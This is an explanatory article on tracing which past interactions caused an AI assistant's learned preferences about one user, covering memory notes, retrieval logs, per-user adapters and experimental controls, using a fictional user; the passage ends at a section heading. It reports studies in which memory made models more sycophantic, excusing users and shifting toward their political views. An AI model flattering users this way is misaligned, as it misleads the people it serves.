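# Tracing which interactions caused an assistant's learned preferences about a user

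## How an assistant comes to hold preferences about one user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini adapt to the people who use them. Someone who has used one for a year may get shorter answers than a new user, different restaurant recommendations, or a different slant on a political question. These differences come from the person's earlier *interactions* with the assistant. An interaction is anything the user did that could have shaped the assistant, such as a message, a conversation, a rating, an edit or an instruction. A *learned preference* is a measurable tendency in the assistant's answers to one user that is absent or weaker when the assistant gets the same requests without that user's history. Tracing a learned preference means finding out which interactions caused it.

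A learned preference describes how the assistant answers, and the user may not share it. For example, a hypothetical user, Mara, once asked her assistant for recipes because her vegetarian sister was coming to visit. The assistant stored the note "Mara is vegetarian" and now suggests only vegetarian restaurants whenever she asks where to eat. It has also given her short answers since she rated several long ones badly.

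Mara is fictional, but the restaurant mistake is a known fault. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical account of personalization in Gemini, lists confusion between the user's tastes and a relative's among the product's limitations. For example, Gemini might treat a receipt for heavy metal tickets as a sign that the user likes the music, when the user bought them as a birthday present for a brother. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives another example, in which hundreds of photos show a parent at a golf course, but the parent doesn't love golf and goes there because of a son.

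The brief answers are probably harder to trace than the note about vegetarianism, even though the bad ratings fit the change to shorter answers. Mara can open the note and read it, but a rating may not leave any text for her to read.

### Context and weights

Each of these assistants is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is (a word or a fragment of one). It writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again. The computation uses billions of numbers called weights. During training, the developer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. They then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. Ordinarily, the model uses the same weights for Mara as for everybody else.

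The model's *context* is the text it reads when it writes an answer. It includes Mara's question, the earlier turns of the conversation, the developer's general instructions, and any notes about her that the surrounding software has added. A fact about Mara can affect an answer in two main ways, as text in the context or as a change to the weights.

Contexts are large but they run out. Gemini 3's held a million tokens in January 2026, and by Venkatachary's account one user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. The software has to select, and a common way to select is retrieval by text similarity. A separate model, usually a small one, converts each stored passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on related subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question *q* arrives, the software converts it too, and scores every stored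 passage *d* by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

It then copies the passages with the highest scores into the context. "Where should I take my team for dinner?" shares no words with "Mara is vegetarian", but the pair would probably score well because both are about food. The score doesn't measure whether the passage is true, or whether the vegetarian is Mara or her sister.

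Changing the weights takes fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. For each example or batch of examples, the procedure computes a number *L* (the loss) that is high when the model did badly, and moves the weights θ a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ)

Here η sets the size of the step. Thousands of examples adjust the same numbers in this way, so the result contains no separate record of each example that an investigator could look up.

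A *per-user adapter* is a small set of extra weights fine-tuned on one user's history while the main model stays fixed. The usual technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A language model consists largely of big matrices of weights. LoRA keeps such a matrix *W* fixed and trains a correction, so that the model computes with *W* + *sBA*, where *s* is a scaling constant and *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, so there are 65,536 numbers to train, about 0.4% as many.

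### Six places to hold a preference

Custom instructions are the simplest source of preferences. The user types them into a settings page, and the software stores them as written and usually adds them to the context of each new chat. If Mara had typed "keep answers short" there, opening the page would have solved her second puzzle.

The assistant itself can write *notes*, which are pieces of text about the user that it stores and can read later. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post on a new memory system, describes how ChatGPT's first version, from April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and mostly on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. Later designs need less prompting. A note can affect what the model does whenever the software places it in the context, and the effect may begin before the model starts its answer. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* gives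 dietary preferences as an example of something that can refine a web search for restaurants. In Mara's case, the assistant could add "vegetarian" to the search query, and every result would then be a vegetarian restaurant.

Notes can also outlast the conversations they came from. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, it told users that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations" and that deleting a chat leaves its memories in place. This helps with continuity but makes it harder to find out where a note came from.

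A continually rewritten summary is a step further removed from the original conversations. A background process reads many conversations and writes one description of the user, then revises it as more arrive. OpenAI calls its version dreaming, and gives the example of "You're going to Singapore in July" becoming "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. A single clause in the summary can be based on one chat or a dozen. The system stores the current text, so the wording that shaped an answer last month may no longer exist.

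With searchable past chats, the system keeps the transcripts without distilling them, and a search brings passages into the context when they seem relevant. These transcripts are a second possible source of Mara's mistake. Even with no note on file, a search could turn up the old request for vegetarian recipes, and the model could draw the same wrong conclusion from it each time. Notes, summaries and searchable chats together make up a user's *memory store*.

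A per-user adapter is trained on the user's past inputs and outputs, but it contains only numbers. It is applied to every answer to that user, whatever the subject, with no retrieval step to decide whether it is relevant. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such configuration uses 4.19 million parameters per user. At two bytes each, that is about 8 megabytes per user, or some 840 terabytes for a hundred million users. A large company could store that much, but training an adapter for each user and loading the right one for each request would probably be harder.

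The same paper tests how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user by looking for directions of change that recur across adapters fitted separately to different users. In one group of users, it found 32 directions that accounted for between 54% and 68% of the size of the updates in other users' adapters (measured as squared magnitude), against less than 1% for random directions. A good part of what training put into Mara's adapter might therefore have gone into any user's, which should worry anyone who hopes to work out a user's history from an adapter. The paper's alternative method shares nearly everything across users and fits only eight numbers to each person, which act on the model's internal signals while it runs.

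The last place is the shared model. Companies collect conversations and ratings from large numbers of people and train the next version on them, so that the kinds of answer people rated well become more probable. This training changes the weights used to answer every user. Mara's thumbs-down may be among the millions of ratings used. But if the new model gives everyone short answers, including users with no history, its brevity is not a learned preference about Mara as defined above, though her ratings might have contributed a little to it.

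### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini used in late 2026

All three assistants stored what they had learned about a user mainly as text. The table draws on the companies' own pages, chiefly the OpenAI help page and Google technical account already mentioned, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and Google's *Personal Intelligence*. The row on the rewritten summary also draws on press reports about Gemini.

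| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | Custom instructions | Requests to remember something; edits to a memory topic | Custom instructions; requests to remember something |
| Saved notes | Saved memories, now the "legacy" option | Topics, which Claude writes during chats | Items the user asked it to remember |
| Rewritten summary | Yes, from many chats | Project summaries; a daily summary in the older system for Enterprise plans | An editable Memory summary |
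| Past chats | Yes, when likely to help | Yes, by search, on paid plans | Yes, when likely to help |
| Other sources | Library files; connected apps such as Gmail | Tasks in Cowork, its agent product, when run in the cloud | Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, if connected |
| Per-user adapter | None described | None described | None described |
| Training of the shared model | Personal accounts' chats and memories, unless the user opts out | Not covered in the memory pages | Prompts, responses and the excerpts and inferences behind them |

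Per-user adapters look like a research technique for now. None of the three companies describes training separate weights for each user, and the examples come from research papers. But companies do not publish everything about their systems, and smaller products may do things differently.

ChatGPT and Claude have moved in nearly opposite directions. OpenAI began with an explicit list of notes, added background synthesis in April 2025, and in June 2026 began rolling out a system built on synthesis. Anthropic used to summarize conversations every 24 hours, but now has Claude save separate topics while the user is chatting. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, these are short files that the user can read, edit or delete one at a time. A preference is easier to trace in a short file about one topic than in a synthesized profile. However, topics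 saved from a conversation remain after the user deletes it, whereas the older system removed deleted conversations from its summary.

Gemini draws on the widest range of material. Venkatachary describes "context packing", in which the software searches the connected apps and condenses what it finds to fit the model's context. A preference can therefore start with an email or a photo that the user never showed the assistant. Google leaves these app connections off by default, but its announcement for Canada, *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, describes the use of past chats as on by default. In November 2026 Gemini gained a Memory summary page. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found that the page sorts details into categories such as relationships, work and preferences, and offers a history of changes. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete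 what Gemini knows about you*, asked Gemini to forget that she had two cats. Gemini could then no longer answer how many cats she had, although it recalled that she had changed something about cats. Neither Keverenge nor Ellis establishes whether the model reads this summary itself or a fuller record.

OpenAI warns on its help page that its summary page may omit details that are less relevant or that come from sources the product does not list individually. ChatGPT can also show sources under an answer, with a similar warning that the list may be incomplete.

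Some preferences are imported from another company's assistant. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) explains how to bring memories into Gemini from a rival. The user asks the old assistant for a summary of her preferences and pastes in the reply. Claude accepts imports too. If Mara had switched assistants this way, "Mara is vegetarian" could have arrived already written, and the conversation about her sister would be on the other company's servers.

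These products are built to remember preferences such as diet. OpenAI uses "I'm vegetarian" as its example of a personal preference that ChatGPT should follow, and Google suggests saving "Always give me vegetarian recipes" in an older help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Claude is a partial exception because Anthropic keeps health and religious belief out of memory unless the user opts in. In its post, Anthropic treats a gluten allergy as one of these sensitive topics but does not specify whether vegetarianism alone would count.

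It is less obvious where Mara's ratings go. Woodward asks users to give a thumbs-down when Gemini personalizes too much, but as feedback to help Google improve the product. None of the three companies' memory pages describes a bad rating directly shortening the same user's later answers. The shorter answers after Mara's bad ratings could come from a note, if she also complained in words, or from a phrase in a rewritten summary. An assistant with per-user adapters could have learned to be brief from the ratings themselves. The timing could also be a coincidence, if a new version of the shared model was released the same week.

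### Who wants the cause traced

Mara wants sensible restaurant suggestions, and she needs to know where the mistake is stored to fix it. For something ChatGPT has saved as a memory, OpenAI advises deleting the saved memory and the chat where the user first mentioned it, then removing it from any other source where it appears, such as archived chats, files and connected apps. If she deletes only the saved memory, the assistant can still pick up the error from the chat. She may also just want to know why the mistake happened. A person who finds that an assistant has been leaning towards one opinion for months has reason to ask whether she caused it.

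The company can easily fix one wrong note. A note-writing step that regularly turns "recipes for my sister" into a fact about the user is a defect, and it presumably affects many people who have not noticed. Engineers would use a trace to decide which component to change. If the note was wrong from the start, the fault is in the note-writing step. If the note was accurate but the assistant used it where it didn't apply, they should look at retrieval or at how the model handles what it retrieves. If the assistant learned to be brief from ratings, they should look at the training data.

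An outside auditor, such as a regulator's inspector, an academic or an expert in a lawsuit, would use the answer to check the company's account of its own product. The auditor might check whether a deleted note still affects answers, or whether a political slant came from the user's conversations or would have appeared for anyone. The auditor cannot take the assistant's explanation or the company's word as proof, and often has to work with existing records, which can be sparse. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, for instance, Anthropic does not log individual members' edits to their memory, so the audit log would have no entry for Mara's correction to her note.

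## Measuring the preference and finding where it is stored

"It seems to think I'm vegetarian" is an impression from a few answers, and Mara probably remembers the annoying ones best. Before anyone looks for the cause, she needs to know how much more often the assistant suggests only vegetarian restaurants with her history than without it.

Mara first writes a fixed set of restaurant requests, say twenty, before seeing any answers. They cover different towns, budgets and occasions, and none of them mentions diet. She sends each request in two new chats, one with her history available and one without. Both chats need the same request because it affects which notes the software retrieves and what a good answer looks like. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), a paper on choosing which memories an AI agent should keep, treats this as confounding. If Mara instead searched her old chats and compared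 the answers that used the note with those that didn't, she would mostly be comparing questions about food with questions about other things.

The scoring rule gives an answer 1 if every restaurant it names is vegetarian and 0 otherwise, so an answer that includes a steakhouse with a good salad scores 0. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which answers were generated with access to the history. *ConMem* (2026), a method for testing whether stored memories help or harm, takes the same precaution when comparing the quality of answers with and without a memory.

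A person can score forty answers by hand, but large studies usually give the job to another language model, which makes mistakes. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, checked their model judge on 300 answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. If a judge gives the wrong score at the same rate *e* whatever the answer, the measured difference is (1 − 2*e*) times the true one. With 18.5% of scores wrong, a true difference of 80 percentage points would be measured as about 50.

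Suppose that 18 of Mara's 20 answers with memory are vegetarian-only, against 2 of the 20 without. Writing *y* for an answer's score and *n* for the number of requests, the estimated effect is

effect = (1/*n*) Σ (*y*<sub>with</sub> − *y*<sub>without</sub>) = 18/20 − 2/20 = 0.80

or 80 percentage points. The 2 answers out of 20 are a reminder that a user with no history would sometimes get a vegetarian-only list too.

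### How much twenty requests can establish

The model picks its tokens partly at random, so a second run might give 17 and 3. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion *p* is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for 18 out of 20 runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula usually understates the uncertainty in small samples. One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval, with *z* = 1.96:

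[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives a range of 70% to 97% with memory and 3% to 30% without. A related method for differences gives an effect of about 52 to 90 percentage points. Mara's effect is therefore large enough to justify looking for a cause, though its exact size is uncertain. The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both came from the same requests, so a paired analysis would probably narrow the range.

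Making each request five times would produce a hundred answers per side, but they wouldn't be independent, because answers to the same request tend to resemble each other. Bowyer and colleagues simulated such grouped data, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave intervals of the right width. New requests are more useful than repeats if Mara wants to know about restaurant advice in general, but she should repeat a question if she cares about that one in particular.

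Anyone who can run the model directly can also remove some of the sampling noise. *Jacobian-Causal Memory Control for Persistent Memory in Language Model Systems* (2026) averages over pairs of runs that share the same random draws, so chance affects both runs in a pair alike. Without shared draws, as in an ordinary chat app, the interval must be wide enough to cover the sampling noise.

### Why remove a note that shouldn't matter

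Turning memory off removes every other note along with "Mara is vegetarian". It also shortens the context and may remove a standing instruction to personalize answers. Any of these changes could affect what the model writes.

That last possibility turned up in a five-day randomized trial at Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot had no information about the control group, received summaries of earlier sessions for the memory group, and received a profile drawn from a questionnaire for a third group. On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had instructions to personalize but no earlier sessions to draw on. Participants in that group already reported less willingness to take its advice than the control group did, by about a third of a standard deviation.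 The researchers suggest that the instructions may explain this.

The trial is also a warning against comparing Mara's answers this month with last year's. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, but they did so in all three groups, and personalization made no detectable difference to the trend. A before-and-after study of the memory group alone could easily have credited the memory. (The trial measured people's reactions rather than the chatbot's answers, so its effect sizes can't be set beside Mara's 80 points.)

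A control is to remove a note unrelated to food, such as "Mara cycles to work", and leave everything else in place, including the personalizing instructions. This shortens the context by about as much as removing the vegetarian note does. If the count moves from 18 to 17, that is roughly the noise to expect. If it drops to 10, removing even an irrelevant note disturbs the answers, so a similar drop after removing the vegetarian note would be weak evidence that the note caused the preference. Removing several irrelevant notes, one at a time, gives a better idea of how much the count usually varies.

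*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a control of this kind on a larger scale. The researchers tested 18 models on 200 cases in which memories from one part of a user's life could intrude on a question about another. The median model failed on 53% of the cases. When the researchers swapped the memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so most of the failures depended on which memories were present. The test design raised the 53% figure, because an automated search had picked out cases that made models fail, and a case counted as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. With three answers, a fault that has a 10% chance of appearing in each one shows up in 27% of cases.

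### What studies of personalized answers have found

Jain and colleagues had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, which produced about 90 queries per person. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and measured the share of answers that found no fault with the user. Adding a memory profile distilled from the student's chats raised that share by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

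The experiment also included a control made of unrelated synthetic conversations. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the students' own raw conversations raised the share by 12 points, and the unrelated ones raised it by 9. Most of the apparent effect of the user's history may therefore have come from simply having a long conversation in the context. The 45-point increase from the memory profile is much harder to explain that way, although the profile also came with an instruction to personalize.

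The students rated the political explanations themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini moved towards a student's views only when the models could infer those views accurately from the conversations. The shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A user who suspects her assistant of political flattery would need far more than twenty requests to detect a shift of that size.

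The largest set of comparisons with and without memory comes from *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), a test of unwarranted personalization. Its 1,700 questions, built around 20 users from a collection of long dialogues, test for irrelevant personal references, undue agreement with the user, and repetitive answers. The researchers ran six models without memory and with each of four memory systems. Every memory system lowered the score, by 26.2% to 61.1% relative to the no-memory score.

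One group of questions is close to Mara's problem. For example, a user who plays basketball asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover quickly, and a good answer ignores the user's basketball. On these questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.6 out of 100 without memory, 59.0 with simple retrieval by similarity, and 36.6 with the worst of the more elaborate systems. Mara's assistant made the reverse mistake of applying to her something about a person she mentioned.

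Hu and colleagues kept a question only if annotators had judged the answer given with memory inappropriate compared with the one given without it. This makes the benchmark useful for comparing memory systems but a poor way to estimate how often the fault occurs in daily use. On questions that invite the assistant to confirm something the user never told it, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26.4 without memory and 14.0 to 17.1 with it. Someone who tested the assistant only with memory would have blamed memory for a fault that was mostly present without it.

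Models also wrongly apply a user's stored preferences to messages meant for other people. *BenchPreS* (2026) had models write formal messages, for instance to a tax official, with the user's preferences in memory. The worst model applied preferences in 86.48% of the cases where it should have left them out.

A blank model is a poor substitute for one user's baseline. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users enter the same 13 prompts in their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the developer interface and 35% of the time in users' accounts. Accounts clearly give more varied answers. But each user asked only once, and a chat app can differ from the developer interface in more than memory, so the gap can't be attributed to any user's history. Mara should run both halves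 of her test in the same app.

### Checking one store at a time

Once the effect is clear, the next step is to find which of the possible stores holds the preference. The checks run from broad to narrow. After the first, each check turns off one more source and keeps the earlier ones off.

| Check | If the vegetarian-only answers stop | If they continue |
|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized chat | Text about Mara is responsible | Suspect the shared model, the requests themselves, or an adapter that is still attached |
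| Custom instructions off | Her typed instructions were necessary | Her instructions aren't the only source |
| Notes off | A note or summary was necessary, given that the instructions were off | Instructions and notes together aren't the only source |
| Chat history off | Past chats were the remaining source | Look at connected apps and files |
| Adapter detached | The adapter's weights hold the preference | Only the shared model and the requests remain |

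ChatGPT's temporary chats are suited to the first check. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a user can start one as either "Personalized" or "Unpersonalized", and neither type creates or updates memories unless the user saves the chat. Mara can therefore run all forty requests without adding forty restaurant conversations to the history she is examining. She has to choose the type before her first message, so each request needs its own chat. An unpersonalized chat may still draw on limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations, but this is unlikely to affect restaurant advice.

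That check is also very coarse, because it drops memory, custom instructions and plugins all at once. OpenAI explains that turning off saved memories also turns off the use of chat history, so Mara can't turn off only her notes. She can, however, turn off chat history and keep saved memories, so in ChatGPT it makes sense to swap the third and fourth checks. If the answers stay vegetarian with chat history off but stop being vegetarian when saved memories are off too, a saved memory was keeping them that way.

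Turning off chat history can destroy evidence, because information that ChatGPT has remembered from past chats is then due for deletion within 30 days. The chats themselves remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if Mara turns the feature back on, but the new text may not match the old. She should copy her memory summary and saved memories before changing any settings. Changes may also not take effect immediately, so a test run a minute later may still reflect the old state.

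Only the company, or a researcher running an open model, can run the last check. If the model uses a LoRA adapter, they can set its scaling constant *s* to zero, which restores the original weights exactly. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cannot change this setting.

The same procedure works for Mara's short answers, with word counts in place of the restaurant score. If answers are just as short in unpersonalized chats, the most likely explanation is a change to the shared model that happened to come after her bad ratings. If the answers are much longer there, some text about her is shortening them, and she can look for a phrase such as "prefers concise answers".

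### Choosing what to change and what to measure

The answer to "Did that conversation cause this?" depends on three choices. The first is the unit. Mara could ask about the message that mentioned her sister, the whole conversation, the note that came out of it, or a rating. The answers can differ, since either the note or the conversation can remain after the other is deleted. A question about the conversation can also involve later messages, because Mara might have asked different things afterwards if it had never happened.

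The second choice is how to change the note. Removing it tests whether its presence matters. Replacing it with "Mara's sister is vegetarian" tests the effect of that particular mistake while keeping the subject and length about the same. Rewording it as "Mara doesn't eat meat" tests whether the effect depends on the exact phrasing. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares answers with no memory, with the original memory and with an altered version. A memory that helps only in its original wording counts as unreliable.

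The third is the outcome, which can be a general tendency or one particular answer. Nobody can rerun last Tuesday's suggestion with the same random draws and no note, but the rates give an estimate. If memory never makes a vegetarian-only answer *less* likely, then about 2 of every 18 such answers given with memory would have been vegetarian-only without it. The chance that Tuesday's answer depended on her history is therefore about 16 in 18, or 89%, assuming Tuesday's request resembled the twenty in the test.

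The outcome should also be something the assistant does. Asking "Am I vegetarian?" checks whether the information is available, but the assistant might answer yes and still recommend a steakhouse. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks couldn't separate failing to remember a preference from failing to act on it, because none of them tested both for the same preference.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

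A cause is *necessary* if the tendency disappears without it while everything else stays as it was. It is *sufficient* if it produces the tendency when added to an otherwise empty history. With answers that vary at random, both are matters of degree. Suppose Mara's assistant can draw on both the note and the old recipe chat, and she manages to test every combination (again with invented numbers):

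| Note available | Recipe chat available | Vegetarian-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 18 of 20 |
| No | Yes | 15 of 20 |
| Yes | No | 17 of 20 |
| No | No | 2 of 20 |

Removing the note lowers the count from 18 to 15 out of twenty requests, a drop that could easily be noise, and removing the chat lowers it to 17. An auditor who tried each removal separately might conclude that neither source caused the preference, even though either one alone can produce nearly the whole effect. OpenAI's advice to delete both the memory and the chat therefore makes sense.

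In the opposite case, two texts produce the preference together, but neither would do much alone. Suppose the assistant ignored the note until Mara typed "always take my diet into account" into her custom instructions. Removing either text now ends the vegetarian-only answers, so each removal shows an effect of about 16 answers. Adding the two together would give twice the actual effect.

Telling these cases apart requires removing one item from the full history in one test and adding one item to an empty history in another. ChatGPT's switches allow only some of the combinations. For example, the row with the chat but no note requires deleting the individual note, because turning off saved memories would also remove access to the chat.

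Removing a note may also change nothing because the software never retrieved it. *Causal Memory Policy* points out that the answers with and without the note then come from identical contexts, so the measured effect is close to zero, however strong it would be if the note were retrieved. Mara can't tell from her counts whether a note is harmless or was never retrieved during her twenty requests. She also needs to know what was in the context each time.

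## Reading the retrieval log

A *retrieval log* lists which notes or past chats the software placed in the context for a given answer. Mara probably can't see it in a consumer app, but the company's engineers can, and an outside auditor can ask for it.

### How a request leads to a set of notes

Suppose Mara asks, "Where should I take my team for dinner on Thursday?" Some text about her, such as her custom instructions, goes into the context without any search. To select the rest, the software turns her request into a search query, which may be her exact words or a model's rewrite of them. It scores the stored items against the query, drops any below a minimum score, sorts the rest and copies the top few into the context. In the experiments for *Causal Memory Policy*, for example, ordinary retrieval kept at most six items, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3.

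The way the software scores items makes a large difference. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, compared three methods on 1,540 questions about long conversations, retrieving five items per question. On average, 73.4% of answers were correct with cosine similarity and 57.1% with BM25, which scores items by the words they share with the query. BM25 would miss "Mara is vegetarian" if the query were Mara's exact question. The best method, at 77.2%, took the top ten items from each of the other two and had a language model pick five from the combined list.

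### What to record

A useful log entry contains the request, the search query, the candidates with their scores, and the items that went into the context. It also gives the version of each item, the versions of the language model and the search index, and the time. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, recommends recording much the same for each retrieval, along with what later used the retrieved items. In Mara's case, that could be a web search to which the assistant added "vegetarian".

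The model version matters because a note's effect can change when the company updates the model. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several memory systems with three language models and found that their benefit depended on the model. None reliably improved Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the same study, one memory system's search failed in 27 of 360 runs. A log should record such failures, since an empty list of notes could otherwise suggest that the store held nothing relevant.

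Here is an invented entry for Mara's request, from a system with room for three items:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 17 November 2026, 18:42 |
| Request | "Where should I take my team for dinner on Thursday?" |
| Search query | Same as the request |
| Language model | Version 5.2 |
| Search index | Version 3, built on 1 November |

| Rank | Candidate | Version | Score | In the context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
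| 1 | Note: "Mara often takes her team out to eat" | 1 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 2 | Note: "Mara is vegetarian" | 1 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 3 | Note: "Mara likes to eat before eight" | 2 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 4 | Chat of 14 March: recipes for her sister's visit | 1 | 0.47 | No |
| 5 | Note: "Mara cycles to work" | 1 | 0.22 | No |

The text retrieved before the model answered included "Mara is vegetarian" but not the March chat, so nothing in it showed that the vegetarian was her sister.

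The chat was also nearly included. If Mara deletes the note, the chat moves up to third place and enters the context. That would explain why, in the invented results above, removing the note lowered the count of vegetarian-only answers by just three, from 18 to 15. An engineer who logged only the three chosen items would not know that the chat would replace the note.

The entry doesn't establish that the note caused a vegetarian-only list, since the assistant occasionally gave one without memory too.

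### Stored, retrieved and influential

Three facts about a note are easy to confuse: the system stored it, the software retrieved it for a particular answer, and it changed that answer. Mara can confirm that a note is stored by opening her memory page, and the log shows whether it was retrieved. Showing that it changed the answer requires evidence about the *counterfactual*, meaning what the assistant would have done if the note had been absent or different.

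Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, where "use" means that the software supplied an item to a step, and "depend-on" means that the step would have gone differently without it. Software can log use automatically, but developers have to infer dependence, for example by removing the item and running the step again. More detailed logs will not reveal it. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep logging at the level of individual steps and put their resources into making runs replayable. For Mara's assistant, that would mean saving the exact context and the model's settings so that an engineer could repeat the request without the note.

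Retrieved notes often don't have the expected effect. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave AI agents simulated office tasks that depended on a fact from an earlier session, such as an agreed refund. In the hardest tasks, the fact had since changed. The software retrieved the current value in 55 of these cases, but the agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, acted on it in only 30. Often the old value was in the context too, and the agent chose it or asked which was right. The count of 30 is slightly low because the automatic check sometimes missed a value that the agent had used in a different format.

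A model may also read a memory and not act on it. When Mishra and Mishra tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the refund tasks, it sometimes quoted the remembered amount but declined to pay because only the user's word supported the change. A test that checked only whether the model paid the refund would have missed the memory's effect on what it wrote.

Many of the items in a typical log are irrelevant. Yuan and colleagues had a language model judge each retrieved item, and it rated only 11% to 29% of them relevant, depending on how the system stored and searched its memories. Between 7% and 29% of answers were unchanged from those written without any memory. In *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, irrelevant memories changed the task score by an average of −0.009, compared with +0.307 for useful ones. These scores measure task success, so they might not reflect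 a memory that changed only an answer's tone or length.

A note's presence in the log is therefore weak evidence that it influenced the answer. If the log is complete, a note's absence is much stronger evidence that it didn't, because the model can't respond to text it never received. The same information may still have reached the model another way, such as through a summary of the same chat or an earlier answer in the conversation.

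### When nobody kept a log

Without a log, an investigator can run the old request against the current memory store and see which notes come up. If the notes, the query, the index and the settings are unchanged, an exact similarity search will return the same notes as before. The investigator can also check creation dates, since a note written after the answer can't have contributed to it.

But the store has usually changed, and a note's rank depends on what else is there. Five newer notes about restaurants could push "Mara is vegetarian" out of the top three today, although it was in the context last month. *Causal Memory Policy* reports that when about a tenth of the candidate memories were randomly dropped, the search returned the same set only 52.2% of the time.

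A new index can do as much damage, because changing the model that converts text into vectors changes every score. The scores are often close together. The paper also tested Mem0, a widely used memory system, and looked at 18 memories that contained needed evidence but were never retrieved. Their similarity scores all lay between 0.45 and 0.60, yet their ranks ran from 15th to 296th. With scores this close, a small change in the vectors could move a note past dozens of others.

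Edits are also a problem. If Mara has corrected the note to "Mara's sister is vegetarian", a search today finds the corrected text. Unless the store keeps old versions, the investigator has to guess the earlier wording from whatever copies remain. A store that only adds items is easier to return to an earlier state. In the Mem0 test, all 11,651 recorded operations were additions, so an investigator could approximate the old store by leaving out everything added after the date in question. This won't work for a summary that the system keeps rewriting.

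A reconstruction can support the claim that the software *could* have retrieved a note, and sometimes that it probably did. A log made at the time is better evidence, but an outside auditor may still have reason to doubt it. None of the systems that Wang and colleagues compared is reported to protect its log from later editing, so the auditor has to trust whoever holds it.

### Notes that the software never retrieves

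Even a perfect log contains no evidence about what a note would do if the software never retrieves it. *Causal Memory Policy* puts this as an equation. For a note *m* and a request *q*, with *R* as the set of retrieved items:

*U*(*m* | *q*) = *P*(*m* ∈ *R* | *q*) × *U*<sub>R</sub>(*m* | *q*)

The left side is the effect of having the note in the store. The right side contains the chance that the software retrieves the note and the note's effect once retrieved. The equation holds because the stored notes can affect the answer only through the context.

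Suppose the software retrieves the note "Mara is vegetarian" for 90% of restaurant requests, and the note then makes a vegetarian-only answer 80 percentage points more likely. Its overall effect is 0.9 × 80, or 72 points. Now suppose the March chat always ranks fourth and is never retrieved. Deleting only the chat changes nothing, so its measured effect is zero. But once the note is gone, the chat can produce most of the preference by itself. Retrieval counts are therefore a weak guide to what to delete.

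The researchers measured how often this happens on LongMemEval and LoCoMo, two collections of long conversations with questions about them. They counted a memory as required if the collection's annotations marked it as evidence for the answer. Searching an unchanged store gives the same result every time, so they estimated the chance of retrieval by randomly dropping memories and searching again. On LongMemEval, the software never retrieved 54% of the required memories (61 of 113). It retrieved another 37 more than 80% of the time, and the remaining 15 fell in between. On LoCoMo, it never retrieved 67% of 359 required memories, counting a memory once for each question that needed it.

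Mem0 did better, with 28% never retrieved, but it returned 20 items per search, while the other tests allowed six. Returning more would not have helped much. Mem0's stores held 291 items on average, and it would have had to return 138 of them to recover half of the missing memories and 286 to recover 90%.

These rates are probably too high for a case like Mara's. The LongMemEval questions needed evidence from several sessions, such as the total hours a user had spent on different games. Finding one note about diet for a question about dinner should be easier. The results still suggest that a memory page may not show users what the assistant is working from, since a note can stay there for months without the model ever reading it.

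### Setting aside slots for random notes

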